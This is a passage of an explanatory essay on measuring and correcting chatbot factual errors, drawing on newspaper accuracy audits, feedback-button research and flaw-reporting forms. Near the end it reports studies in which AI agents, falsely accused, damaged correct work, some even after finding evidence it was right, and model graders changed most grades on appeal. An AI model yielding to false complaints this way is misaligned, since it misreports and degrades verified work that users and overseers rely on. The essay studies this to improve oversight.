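People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and few expect a stranger to read what they wrote. The broadcasters avoided this privacy problem by asking all the questions themselves. An operator that samples real conversations can't avoid it, but it can limit what the judges see.

The usual first step is to remove names, addresses and other identifying details. OpenAI did this with the conversations it used for a factuality test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models. This sometimes removes details the judge needs. An answer about a medicine may be right for an adult but dangerous for a child, so the patient's age has to stay in.

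Outside judges need much less information. To check the answer about Whitlock, the operator can ask her whether she is the director of the water department, without telling her that a user mentioned her or that the user's basement flooded. If the claim alone would reveal who asked, the operator should find another judge, or drop the answer from the sample and record the omission.

Users should know that the operator samples conversations and should be able to opt out. Opting out can bias the audit, because people who opt out may ask about different things from those who don't, just as the news sources who never returned the questionnaire may have differed from those who did.

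### What test sets and operators' own figures measure

Most published figures on AI errors come from test sets, which are fixed lists of questions with known answers. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a "hallucination rate" of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for its GPT-6.2 Sol. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not how many of all its answers are false.

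Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If it guesses on 59 percent of the other 30, it gives about 18 wrong answers and declines 12 times. A second model that answers only 40 correctly but guesses on 30 percent of the other 60 also gives 18 wrong answers, so the two models make the same number of errors despite very different guessing rates. Artificial Analysis in fact found that Astra answered more factual questions correctly than all but one of the other models it tested.

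A guessing rate is still useful because it shows whether a model tends to admit when it doesn't know something. This matters most on obscure subjects, where the model often doesn't know the answer. But converting the rate into an error rate for a product also requires knowing how often users ask questions the model can't answer and whether the product looks things up first.

Operators have better test material because they can use real conversations. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It counted how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

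OpenAI warns that these rates should be much higher than in ordinary use, because it picked conversations that had already gone wrong. The set also leaves out errors that nobody flagged, such as the answer that called Whitlock the director. Because the set comes from the failures of older models, it may contain few of the mistakes that only a new model makes. It is useful for checking whether known problems are getting rarer, but not for finding out how many problems there are.

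OpenAI has also tried to forecast how a new model will behave before release. For GPT-5.6, it took real conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the next reply, and estimated how many replies per 100,000 would show certain kinds of misbehaviour. To check the method, it ran the same simulation with the previous model and compared the results with that model's real record. Half of the estimates were off by a factor of 1.5 or more, so if the forecast is 20 cases per 100,000, the real number could easily be 13 or 30.

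One of the categories was fabricated facts. OpenAI found these to be very rare, but it considers its AI judge less precise in this category. The judge looks for misbehaviour in the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, so it may catch a model that knowingly makes something up. But a model can also give a wrong answer without doing anything suspicious, for example by repeating Whitlock's title from a faulty press release.

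The GPT-5.2 test comes closer to measuring an ordinary error rate, because OpenAI designed the prompts to resemble real ChatGPT use. Its 5.8 percent is far below the 17 percent of answers in which the broadcasters' journalists found serious factual mistakes. The newer model may explain some of the gap, but the questions were different and an AI model judged the GPT-5.2 answers, so we can't tell from the two figures how much chatbots had improved.

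### How many answers to check

Suppose an operator draws 1,000 answers at random and the judges find errors in 80 of them, or 8 percent. The usual margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of 0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000, or 1.7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 6.3 and 9.7 percent. A range calculated this way should include the true rate in 95 of 100 such audits. The margin is almost the same whether the system gives a million answers a month or a billion. If judging an answer takes ten minutes, the audit takes one person about a month.

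This is precise enough to tell a good system from a bad one, but not to detect small improvements. If next month's audit of another 1,000 answers finds 7 percent, the one-point difference has a margin of error of 2.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The operator would need about 5,300 answers in each audit to reduce that margin to one point.

The margin doesn't account for the judges' mistakes, and they will make some. Suppose they miss a third of the wrong answers and wrongly flag 1 percent of the correct ones. An observed error rate of 8 percent would then mean a true rate of 10.7 percent, outside the range just given. A larger sample wouldn't correct this error, so past a certain point the operator should spend its money on better judges.

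The formula also assumes that the answers are unrelated. Ten answers from each of 100 conversations give a less precise estimate than one answer from each of 1,000, because a conversation that starts with a false fact tends to stay wrong. The broadcasters' study has a similar weakness, because its 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions. Excluding sourcing problems, the share of answers with significant issues ranged from 9 percent for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48 percent for one about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions might have given a noticeably different overall rate.

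Severe errors need a different calculation, because an audit may find none. If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance that none of the 1,000 answers contains one is (1 − *p*) to the power of 1,000. That chance is 37 percent if the rate is 0.1 percent, and 5 percent if the rate is 0.3 percent. An operator who finds no severe errors can therefore rule out rates above about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but cannot rule out lower ones. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate this limit, which is about 3 divided by *n* after *n* answers with no severe error.

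For a system that gives 100 million answers a day, 0.3 percent is 300,000 severe errors a day. The true number could be zero, but no one can tell from the audit. To rule out a rate above one in a million, which would still allow 100 severe errors a day, the judges would have to check 3 million answers and find no severe errors. At ten minutes per answer, that is about 250 years of full-time work for one person.

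The operator can narrow the search by checking the subjects where severe errors are most likely. If health questions make up 5 percent of use, the system gives 5 million health answers a day. With the same amount of work, the operator can check a sample of 1,000 of those answers and, if none contains a severe error, put an upper limit of about 15,000 a day on severe health errors. That limit doesn't cover severe errors about law, money or named people, which would each need a separate sample.

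## Getting people to report the errors they notice

Unless researchers run an audit and ask about errors, newspapers and AI operators depend on people who notice an error to report it, and few do. In the US newspaper audit, only about one in ten of the news sources who identified an error had told the paper.

These sources were better placed to complain than almost anyone, because they knew the facts firsthand and many had already talked to the reporter. But they considered many of the errors too minor to correct, as Maier explains in Nieman Reports. Some thought a correction would do little to set the record straight, and some feared that the newspaper would retaliate. In a large survey of the general public by Associated Press Managing Editors, a group of newspaper editors, many people also said that they don't contact newspapers about mistakes.

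One in ten is a rough figure. Some sources may have read the story closely only when the questionnaire arrived, so they had no earlier chance to report the errors they found. But ordinary readers know and care less about a story than its sources do, so they probably report a smaller share of its errors.

A reader can reasonably ignore a small error in a newspaper, such as a wrong job title. Ignoring the same error from a chatbot can be a serious mistake. A clerk who notices that a chatbot got Dana Whitlock's title wrong sees only one answer, and can't know that 200 other people got the same wrong title that month.

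### What newspapers tried

A corrections box that gives a phone number or an email address also invites readers to report errors. There is little published evidence on how many errors readers report this way. The Guardian's nearly 30,000 complaints in a year show that readers will write to a paper that has someone to deal with them, but nobody knows how many errors those readers noticed and didn't report.

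Many news sites made reporting an error harder than it needed to be. MediaBugs, a project that collected readers' error reports, reviewed 28 news sites in the San Francisco Bay Area. Three quarters had no link for reporting errors on their home or article pages, according to MediaShift (2010). Others made readers follow several links to find the instructions, or listed several feedback addresses without explaining which one was for errors. After a later MediaBugs survey, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that even outlets that listed an address often didn't respond. CNN sent an automatic reply, and Fox News had nothing about corrections on its site.

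MediaBugs was the most ambitious attempt to get people to report the errors they noticed. Its founder, the former newspaper journalist Scott Rosenberg, thought that people didn't bother to report errors because they expected to be ignored, according to The Independent's *MediaBugs, new website for reporting media errors*. Rosenberg borrowed the solution from software developers, who keep a list of known bugs and record what happens to each one. A reader chose a type of error, described it and added evidence. MediaBugs then contacted the news outlet and posted the response publicly.

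One early report was about a theatre listing in the East Bay Express, which sent people to the Jewish Community Center in San Francisco for a show that was actually at The Jewish Theater. The reader linked to the theatre's own page as proof, according to Nieman Lab. Someone had already pointed out the mistake in a comment, but the wrong venue was still on the paper's home page. This was typical. MediaShift reported that readers had already left comments on the outlets' own sites about both of the first errors that MediaBugs got corrected. The comments had sat there for days, and nobody who could fix the errors had acted on them.

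MediaBugs never attracted many users. It had a $335,000 grant from the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism projects, but by March 2012 it had collected only 162 reports, about seven a month, according to Nieman Lab (2012). At the error rate in the US audit, one newspaper that prints 20 local stories a day would publish more than seven stories with factual errors in a single day. Opening the site to the whole country brought in no significant new group of users, according to Knight Foundation's *Experiments in Media Innovation* (2012).

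To use MediaBugs, readers had to know it existed and leave the article, and few newsrooms adopted it. Rosenberg had expected newsrooms to be the biggest obstacle. In *‘There’s No Problem!’ Newsrooms in Denial About Rampant Errors*, Rosenberg (2011) urged news outlets to ask their own audiences for error reports and make clear that they would respond.

National Public Radio had more success after it adopted a vigorous policy to identify and correct mistakes. Its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years, according to Nieman Reports. NPR almost certainly didn't start making 20 times as many errors, so it must have been missing or ignoring most of them before. The figures don't show how much of the increase came from new reports and how much from staff taking the kinds of reports they already received more seriously.

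### Feedback buttons on AI products

Most chatbots avoid one of MediaBugs' problems because the feedback button is next to the answer. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay on *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, which examined 40 products with generative AI features. Thirty-two of them, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, asked users for feedback on those features. The researchers recorded how each feedback tool worked, from the position of the button to the wording of the thank-you message.

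Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, rated the feedback tools of 12 products. Each employee rated three products on 11 criteria, such as how easy the button was to find, using a four-point scale from "very poorly" to "very well". Frik and colleagues report that the dedicated AI tools did no better overall than AI features on shopping sites, but they don't publish the average scores. Four of the 12 products were eBay's own, so the employees were partly rating their own company's work.

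Finally, the researchers built a prototype and tried it on 13 eBay users. Each user watched a clip of an AI feature, imagined that it had gone wrong in a particular way, and thought aloud while showing how they would report the error to eBay.

Each fault they found would reduce the number of reports. Some feedback buttons appeared only when the user hovered over the answer or held a finger on it, and some mobile apps had no feedback option even though the website did. Test users readily chose the thumbs-down for an unhelpful answer, but for something more serious, some of them thought it was only a vote and looked in a menu for a way to report the problem. The ready-made complaints could also be confusing. One product offered "being lazy" as a complaint about the AI, and the eBay employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", a distinction that matters a great deal to an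 operator that wants to count factual errors.

Most products also didn't explain what would happen to the feedback. Some test users doubted that anyone would read it or fix the problem, much as the newspaper sources had.

Frik and colleagues recommend putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons directly below a simple answer, with a bold label such as "Share feedback". Pressing one should open a short form that lists six to eight common complaints, with "Other" last, and includes a text box of reasonable size. Users should be able to pick several complaints or skip the form. Serious problems should have a separate "Report a problem" link. The thank-you message should point to customer support but not promise a personal reply.

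This is sensible advice, though nobody has shown that it makes people report more errors. The test users received $50 each, and the researchers told them to report a problem. Their reactions show whether people can understand the form, but not whether they would bother to use it at home. I also expect a bare thank-you to do little for people who think reporting is pointless.

 An automatic message a few weeks later, telling the clerk that the chatbot now gets Whitlock's title right, might do more.

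### How many users notice errors, and how many report them

Users have to notice an error before they can report it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70 percent of whom thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 usable answers to an open question about whether people check the results, 75 percent described checking at least sometimes, including 13 percent that described always checking, and 24 percent described checking rarely or never.

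These figures are probably somewhat high, because people like to present themselves as careful. Checking can also mean different things. A quarter of the people who answered compared the AI's answer with other sources, such as a search engine or the pages that the AI cited. Others just read the answer through. Common reasons for not checking were that people trusted the AI, or that checking would defeat the purpose of using it.

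About 11 percent checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. This catches absurd answers but not plausible mistakes, such as calling the deputy director of the water department its director.

Even chatbot users who check an answer and find an error have little reason to report it, because once they have looked up the correct information, they can get on with their task. A news source whose job title is wrong in the paper, by contrast, has a personal stake in getting it fixed. The people in the survey responded well to messages that invited feedback and explained that it helps improve the AI, but approving of such a message is much easier than reporting an error.

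Little public data exists on how often users press feedback buttons or correct a chatbot in their next message. Even a count of button presses wouldn't show how often people report the errors they notice, because they also press thumbs-down when an answer is too long, when the chatbot refuses a request, or when they dislike a true answer.

An operator can measure the reporting rate by combining its feedback records with an audit. Suppose judges find 80 wrong answers in a random sample of 1,000, and users had reported 2 of them. The estimated reporting rate is 2.5 percent, but with so few reports the true rate could be from about 0.3 to 9 percent. After a year of monthly audits with the same results, the operator would have 24 reports for 960 wrong answers, and the range would narrow to about 1.6 to 3.7 percent.

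The operator should also count corrections that users make in conversation. If the clerk types "No, she's the deputy director", the chatbot may apologize and use the right title for the rest of the conversation. The clerk will probably think the error is fixed, but the next person to ask may still get the wrong title. As with the comment under the theatre listing, someone has reported the error in a place that nobody checks.

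Some of Frik and colleagues' test users expected to be able to report serious problems by telling the chatbot. Operators could make that work by having the chatbot offer to pass on the correction, or by searching stored conversations for replies like the clerk's. Some of these corrections will be wrong, so operators would have to check them first.

### Where researchers report flaws

Independent researchers test AI systems for dangerous or unreliable behaviour. According to Longpre and Appel in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, many of them don't report the flaws they find, or they tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

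Some people don't report errors because they fear reprisal, as some newspaper sources did. An operator's terms of use may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, so a researcher who reports a flaw may be admitting to a breach of contract. Longpre and Appel want operators to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules.

Another reason is that researchers often don't know where to report. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know about the existing reporting systems or couldn't tell which one applied. Longpre and colleagues also compared 12 of these systems, run by AI developers, security organizations and databases of AI failures. Only three accept anonymous reports. The table shows seven of the 12, along with FLARE-AI, the shared form they propose. The number of fields is given as a range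 where it depends on earlier answers.

| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (security flaws) | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic (security flaws) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google (AI security flaws) | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center, Carnegie Mellon University | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
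| MITRE ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI (proposed) | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A researcher who finds a flaw in three companies' chatbots may have to fill in three forms with different questions. FLARE-AI would replace them with one form, which works roughly like this:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops there and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
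2. The first two answers determine whether the report concerns a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The reporter then sees only the questions that apply.
3. The reporter identifies the AI system and can leave contact details.
4. The reporter describes the flaw and its effects, and can add evidence and instructions for reproducing it. The form displays the relevant company's policies, so that the reporter can point to any that the flaw violates.
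5. The software turns the answers into a file that both people and computers can read. The reporter can download it, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy.
6. The reporter can send the file to any of the suggested developers, security bodies and databases.

The clerk could use this form to report the error in Whitlock's job title, which would count as a hazard with three "no" answers. But hardly anyone would go to that much trouble over a job title, and the form makes more sense for flaws that are serious or affect several companies. Longpre and colleagues improved the form with feedback from 49 experts, including security researchers who used it to report real flaws they had found earlier. They have not yet tested whether it leads to more reports.

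### Short forms and usable detail

The experts disagreed about how long the form should be. People who report flaws wanted few questions, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on. Developers, for example, need to know which version of a model the reporter used and whether the reporter reached it through the developer's own website or another company's product. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name.

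A thumbs-down, by contrast, gives the operator too little information. The answer to the resident with the flooded basement might contain Whitlock's name, her title, an office address and a deadline. If the clerk presses thumbs-down and leaves, the operator can't tell which of these is wrong, or whether the clerk just found the answer rude. But if the operator requires details, the clerk may close the form without sending even the thumbs-down, as Frik and colleagues warn.

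The operator can avoid much of this conflict by not asking for information it already has. Its records can supply the question, the answer, the time, the system version and any web pages the system used. The clerk then only has to explain what is wrong, what is right and how they know. "Whitlock is the deputy director, see the city's staff list" covers all three in one line.

Users should know what data is sent with their report. Many of the test users expected eBay to receive the AI's answer and the conversation that led to it, but only two thought of other data, such as their location or purchase history. Some of the products sent the thumbs-down before showing the privacy notice.

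Researchers outside the company don't have its records, so their reports need more detail. Longpre and Appel recommend including how often the bad output appears. A report that the chatbot gave the wrong title in 4 of 20 tries would help the employee who asked twice and got the right title both times.

### People who can't report an error

The resident with the flooded basement won't press thumbs-down, however good the button is, because the answer looks fine. The reports an operator receives are therefore skewed toward errors that users can recognize. An operator that decides what to repair by counting reports may spend its time on those errors and neglect the ones that mislead users.

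Whitlock never sees the wrong answer, so she has no report button to press. Even if the misdirected claim reaches her and the resident tells her where the mistake came from, she may not have an account with the chatbot. The operator needs a public form that people like her can use without an account or a copy of the conversation, though the form will help only those who find out about the error.

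### Asking people instead of waiting for them

Newspaper sources rarely volunteered the errors they found, but 68 percent of those in Maier's 14-newspaper survey replied when researchers asked them about a story and sent reminders. Many of those who replied had no errors to report, so the response rate isn't directly comparable to the rate at which sources volunteered errors. Still, it suggests that many sources were willing to point out errors if someone made it easy and seemed interested.

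An operator could ask a random sample of users about an answer a week or two after they received it. A feedback button appears when the user has just read the answer, which is often when they know least about whether it is right. Two weeks later, the resident may have heard from the water department that the claim went to the wrong person.

The operator could also ask officials and businesses to check a sample of answers about them. Both surveys would miss people who don't reply, as the newspaper audits did. Users may also be unsettled when a chatbot company follows up on a private question.

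The great advantage of waiting for reports is that it covers every answer. Suppose a system gives 100 million answers a day and makes a particular dangerous error once in a million answers, or about 3,000 times a month. An audit of 1,000 answers would almost certainly miss it. If 1 percent of the users who get the error report it, the operator receives about 30 reports a month.

But an operator can't tell from the number of reports whether the system is getting better or worse. Moving the feedback button to a more visible place could double the reports without any change in the accuracy of the answers. Stray proposed that newsrooms regularly sample their own stories and also collect error reports from readers, and Rosenberg agreed that they need both. For an AI operator, the sample would also include answers like the one the resident received, which no user would have reported.

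## Deciding whether a reported error is an error

When the clerk reports that Dana Whitlock's title is wrong, someone has to decide whether the clerk is right. Some reports are mistaken, so an operator that acts on all of them will sometimes replace a true answer with a false one.

Newspapers also have to decide whether a reported error is an error, and Tillinghast measured how reporters respond to such reports. Most earlier researchers had asked only the news sources about errors, but Tillinghast also took the sources' complaints to the reporters who wrote the stories.

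### What reporters made of 200 claimed errors

In the 1980 San Jose audit, sources returned 270 stories. The 47 reporters who wrote them then filled in a questionnaire about the errors the sources claimed. After Tillinghast set aside complaints about headlines, which reporters don't usually write, 200 claims remained, and the reporters disputed 78 percent of them.

| Group of claims | Claims | Reporters agreed |
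|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 84 | 46% |
| Subjective error | 116 | 5% |
| Reporter aged 35 or younger | 109 | 14% |
| Reporter aged 36 or older | 91 | 40% |
| Reporter with under 10 years in journalism | 89 | 16% |
| Reporter with 10 years or more | 111 | 33% |
| Reporter had worked for 1 or 2 papers | 59 | 47% |
| Reporter had worked for 3 or more | 141 | 16% |

The overall acceptance rate follows from the first two rows. Forty-six percent of 84 is 38.6 and 5 percent of 116 is 5.8, which makes about 44 accepted claims out of 200, or 22 percent. (The other rows imply about 25 percent, a mismatch that Tillinghast doesn't explain.)

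That 22 percent depends heavily on how many of the sources' claims were factual. If 160 of the 200 claims had been factual, the same reporters, judging the same way, would have accepted 38 percent. If only 40 had been factual, they would have accepted 13 percent. So if an AI operator's acceptance rate drops from 38 to 13 percent, its staff may have started rejecting valid complaints, or users may just be complaining more about tone. The operator could tell which by tracking separate rates for factual and subjective claims.

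### When the person complaining is probably right

In a second paper from the same survey, Tillinghast looked at individual claims of error for which the source had supplied a correction and the reporter had responded. The paper lists 18 claims of factual error. Eleven concerned information from or about the source, and reporters conceded ten of those. For instance, they had misspelled Jimenez as Jiminez and dated a 1953 strike to 1945. They conceded only two of the other seven claims, both about misspellings.

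The one exception among the eleven involved a job title. A man who called himself a spokesman during a strike objected that the paper had called him the chief negotiator. The reporter replied that he was the chief negotiator in fact, if not in title. People are usually right about their own titles, but even a disagreement over a title can become an argument about what someone really does.

Most of the claims reporters rejected involved numbers from somewhere else, such as a 318-vote victory that the source said was 480 votes. The reporters said their figures had been correct when they gathered them. If more votes came in later, both sides could be right, so a reviewer needs to know the date of the answer as well as the facts.

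Tillinghast thinks sources are also more likely to be right about subjects in which they are experts. For example, a fire captain complained that a newspaper had called bottle rockets the major cause of fires in the area, when the captain had meant only fires from illegal fireworks. Reporters conceded three of five complaints from experts and none of five from people with no special training in the matter. But the experts' complaints were all about missing qualifications, and the others were all about paraphrases, so the type of complaint may explain the difference.

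Some of the reporters' denials look wrong. One story said that a quarantine covered only moving elms into an area, and a tree specialist pointed out that it also covered moving them within or out of the area. The reporter called this "semantics", but a reader who believed the story could have broken the quarantine by driving a sapling out. In another case, a physician objected to the statement that a baby's head is much larger than the rest of its body. The statement was in the reporter's notes, and the physician admitted that the slip may have happened in the interview. The newspaper reported the interview faithfully but still printed something false, as a chatbot does when it repeats a faulty press release.

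An operator can similarly ask whether the person reporting an error is the subject of the answer, wrote the page it draws on, or works in the field. Most users will fit none of these descriptions, and the operator often can't tell who they are. These questions therefore help more with deciding how much evidence to ask for than with deciding whether the report is correct.

### Honest disagreement and self-defence

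Tillinghast concluded that much of what sources call error is a difference of opinion. The subjective complaints mostly fit this description. A county official thought "sharp" and "charged" were inflammatory words for a remark about a land-use plan. A supporter of a school principal said the school board had forced the principal to request a transfer, and that the story made the request look voluntary. The principal later read another story with the same information and didn't object. Still, whether the board applied pressure is a question of fact, even when it is raised in a complaint about slant.

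Reporters rejected 54 percent of the claims of factual error, which differences of opinion explain less well. In 44 disputed cases, about 60 percent of the reporters said the source was too involved in the events to see them clearly, and nearly 40 percent thought the source might have a pet project to promote. Reporters aren't detached either when they judge complaints about their own stories.

The differences between reporters also suggest that they were defending themselves. Tillinghast argues that if reporters rejected claims only because sources were mistaken, all groups of reporters should reject about the same share. But reporters aged 35 or younger accepted 14 percent of claims, while older reporters accepted 40 percent. Sources had found about as many errors in inexperienced reporters' work as in experienced reporters' work, so the younger reporters probably didn't have fewer errors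 to admit.

The younger reporters may have faced more subjective complaints, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because factual claims would have to make up about 22 percent of the complaints against them and 85 percent of those against their older colleagues. A better objection is that the 200 claims came from at most 47 people, so a few stubborn ones could have shifted the percentages. It is also odd that reporters who had worked for three or more papers conceded so little, since they were probably older on average.

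No independent party checked the disputed claims, although someone could have looked up the spellings and vote counts in an afternoon. Reporters have little reason to admit mistakes they didn't make, so the roughly 39 factual claims they accepted are a sensible minimum for the number that were right. The real number could be anywhere from about 39 to 84. Differences of opinion probably explain most of the subjective disputes, and reporters' self-defence probably explains a fair share of the factual ones.

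### Mistaken reports about AI systems

Users of AI systems also report errors that aren't errors. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a system that trains emergency call-takers in Nashville. An AI plays the caller, and the software then marks the trainee against the agency's rules. Over six months, 190 people used it in 1,120 sessions and could report system errors at any time. In 28 percent of the error reports, trainees had blamed the system for their own mistakes.

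One trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying the caller's address. The recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on, without confirming the spelling or checking the cross-streets as the rules require. The trainee believed that asking was the same as verifying. If the developers had accepted the complaint without checking it, the system would have started to pass people who skip a safety check.

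In Nashville the people making the complaints were defending their own work, whereas in San Jose it was the people judging them. Chen and Ma blame stress. Trainees did dispute more results in harder scenarios, but those scenarios also contain more rules to misunderstand. The 28 percent comes from a single agency and may not apply to an ordinary chatbot, where a clerk correcting a stranger's job title has no grade at stake. Even in Nashville, an operator that attributed every complaint to user error would apparently have been wrong about most of them.

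Many complaints to a general chatbot don't claim an error. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected negative feedback from real conversations and had a model decide whether each piece should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model decided that only 48 percent should. In a typical example of the rest, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The recipe wasn't wrong, because the user hadn't mentioned this before. A human who checked 165 of the model's decisions agreed with 86 percent of them.

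### What happens when a model judges the reports

An operator with thousands of reports a day will want a model to rule on them, but the model may accept whatever complaint it is given. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) used language models to mark programming exams and then to rule on the students' appeals. The models changed the grade in 137 of 185 appeals, or 74 percent, whereas the San Jose reporters had accepted 22 percent of claims. The first marks may have been poor, or the models may have changed grades just because students objected. We can't tell which without an independent check of the new grades.

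Newer models can give in to false error reports. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In each of 365 tasks, the agent's work was correct, but someone then falsely blamed it for a problem. The models damaged the correct work in 12.5 to 60 percent of runs. Some changed the work even after finding evidence that it was right.

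The researchers then told two of the models not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check. The share of runs with damage fell from 42 to 13 percent. The rule is easy to apply and effective, but every accusation in the test was false, so a model that refused to change anything would have scored perfectly. Nobody yet knows how many valid corrections the rule would block.

A model may also fail to recognise a correction. To test this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model revise answers that users had complained about, once with the user's complaint and once without it. A second model, which saw the complaint, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. The researchers kept the pairs in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed it. They then asked a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better, without showing it the complaint.

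The judge should have picked the corrected answer every time, but on real conversations it picked it in 34 percent of 215 pairs written by a larger model and 54 percent of 274 pairs written by a smaller one.

These figures depend on the second model's decisions about which answers were corrected, and those decisions were unreliable on real conversations. When humans labelled 63 of the real cases, their agreement with the model gave a kappa of only 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So some of the "corrected" answers may not have been correct. But bad labels probably can't explain the whole result, because about two-thirds of them would have to be wrong for a perfect judge to score 34 percent.

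The researchers also ran the test on answers in which they had planted errors, so they knew what needed fixing. Kappa was 0.81 on these answers, and the judge picked the corrected answer 55 percent of the time for the larger model and 81 percent for the smaller. The 55 percent is better evidence of a problem than the 34 percent because its labels are more reliable. Both figures come from hard cases, since the researchers kept only errors that the revising model had failed to fix without help.

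The judge also made a simpler comparison, between an original answer and the same answer with a planted error, and preferred the original more than 96 percent of the time. It can spot an error when nothing else differs, but it picks the faulty answer when that answer is better polished. An operator that uses a model judge should therefore show it the complaint and the evidence, and ask whether the specific claim is true rather than which answer is better.

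Asking the same model again catches few of its errors. In the image tasks of *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), a second call to GPT-6.1 caught 4 of the model's 23 errors, while a call to a different model caught 14.

### A procedure and its costs

The first step is to sort the reports into factual claims, subjective claims and new requests like the vegan recipe. One report can contain several of these, as the complaint about the principal did. A model can do a first pass, but the factual claims still aren't easy to settle. *Peerify* (2026) used two models to label 800 claims from reviews of scientific papers. The models disagreed on 41 percent of the factual claims and 38 percent of the subjective ones, and a human had to decide.

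Subjective claims should be reviewed even though they are hard to judge. In the later newspaper audits, severe subjective errors had the strongest link to low credibility, yet reporters almost never accepted these complaints. Staff can rate subjective errors on the same severity scale as factual ones.

Next, staff assume each claim is true, group the claims by type of error, and rank them by severity. This takes little time, but the lowest-ranked claims may wait for months.

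Checking the evidence usually takes the most time. An editor can confirm a job title from a staff list in minutes, but verifying one claim in a technical report can take hours, according to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). In that study, PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written reports in their own fields, including some hidden test claims with known answers. They got 61 percent of the hidden claims right. Over four further rounds, they ruled on disputes in which an AI challenged the existing verdict with written evidence, and their accuracy rose to 91 percent. They were seeing the same claims again and the AIs improved each round, so the format may not explain the whole gain. But it is easy to copy by giving the reviewer the answer, the complaint and the evidence for each.

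Someone who didn't build the system should then decide whether the reported error is real. In Nashville, quality assurance staff compare each report with recordings and logs before developers see it. Google, by contrast, relied on its own clinicians in the dispute over liver tests. An independent reviewer is slower because they have to learn how the system works and need access to its records.

Independent reviewers also disagree, often about how strict to be. Experts who checked AI news reports for *NewsBench* (2026) could differ over whether "most states" fairly described the countries holding some view, and senior experts settled such cases. The operator needs a written standard. It can also save its best reviewers for claims on which models disagree. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert found errors in 27 percent of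 the claims that one model had accepted and a second had disputed, compared with 2 percent of randomly chosen accepted claims. That comparison is based on only five errors, so the ratio is rough.

If the operator rejects a report, the person who made it should be able to appeal to a different reviewer, provided they have new evidence or can point to something the first reviewer misread. Appeals take up senior staff time, and a company that dislikes a true answer about its products may keep appealing to wear the operator down.

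Finally, the reviewer writes down the claim, the evidence and the reason for the decision. This takes a few minutes and creates another record that the operator has to protect, but it lets a manager notice that one reviewer accepts 14 percent of factual claims and another accepts 40 percent.

This example, in which all the figures are invented, shows what this might cost an operator that receives 10,000 written reports a month, which staff sort into 1,000 error types.

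| Step | Items | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort and group | 10,000 reports | 1 | 167 |
| Rank by severity | 1,000 error types | 2 | 33 |
| Check the evidence | 1,000 error types | 15 | 250 |
| Independent decision | 1,000 error types | 5 | 83 |
| Appeals | 50 appeals | 60 | 50 |
| Record the reasons | 1,000 error types | 3 | 50 |
| Total | | | 633 |

That is full-time work for nearly four people. If 700 of the claims involve minor types of error and staff check only one in five of those, they save about 215 hours but leave 560 claims unexamined, some of which are true.

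Suppose the water department's director has been on leave since March and Whitlock has been running the department. An engineer who maintains the chatbot's search software argues, like the reporter in San Jose, that Whitlock is the director in all but name. The independent reviewer checks the staff list, which gives her title as "deputy director", and learns from the department that a separate claims office handles damage claims. The reviewer accepts the clerk's report, rates the error as misleading and writes down why.

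In the same batch, the department's press officer complains that another answer makes the department look slow. The reviewer treats this as a complaint about tone and rejects it. The press officer appeals, disputing the answer's statement that claims usually take months and enclosing records that show most take two weeks. The second reviewer accepts the appeal because it makes a factual claim and supports it with evidence.

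## Why known errors go uncorrected

Once the reviewer has accepted the clerk's report, the operator knows that its chatbot gets Dana Whitlock's title wrong, but the error may still go uncorrected. Maier's 2007 follow-up to the newspaper audit found 23 corrections for 1,220 flawed stories. It also found that complaints from news sources made almost no difference to whether a story was corrected.

### Ten newspapers and 23 corrections

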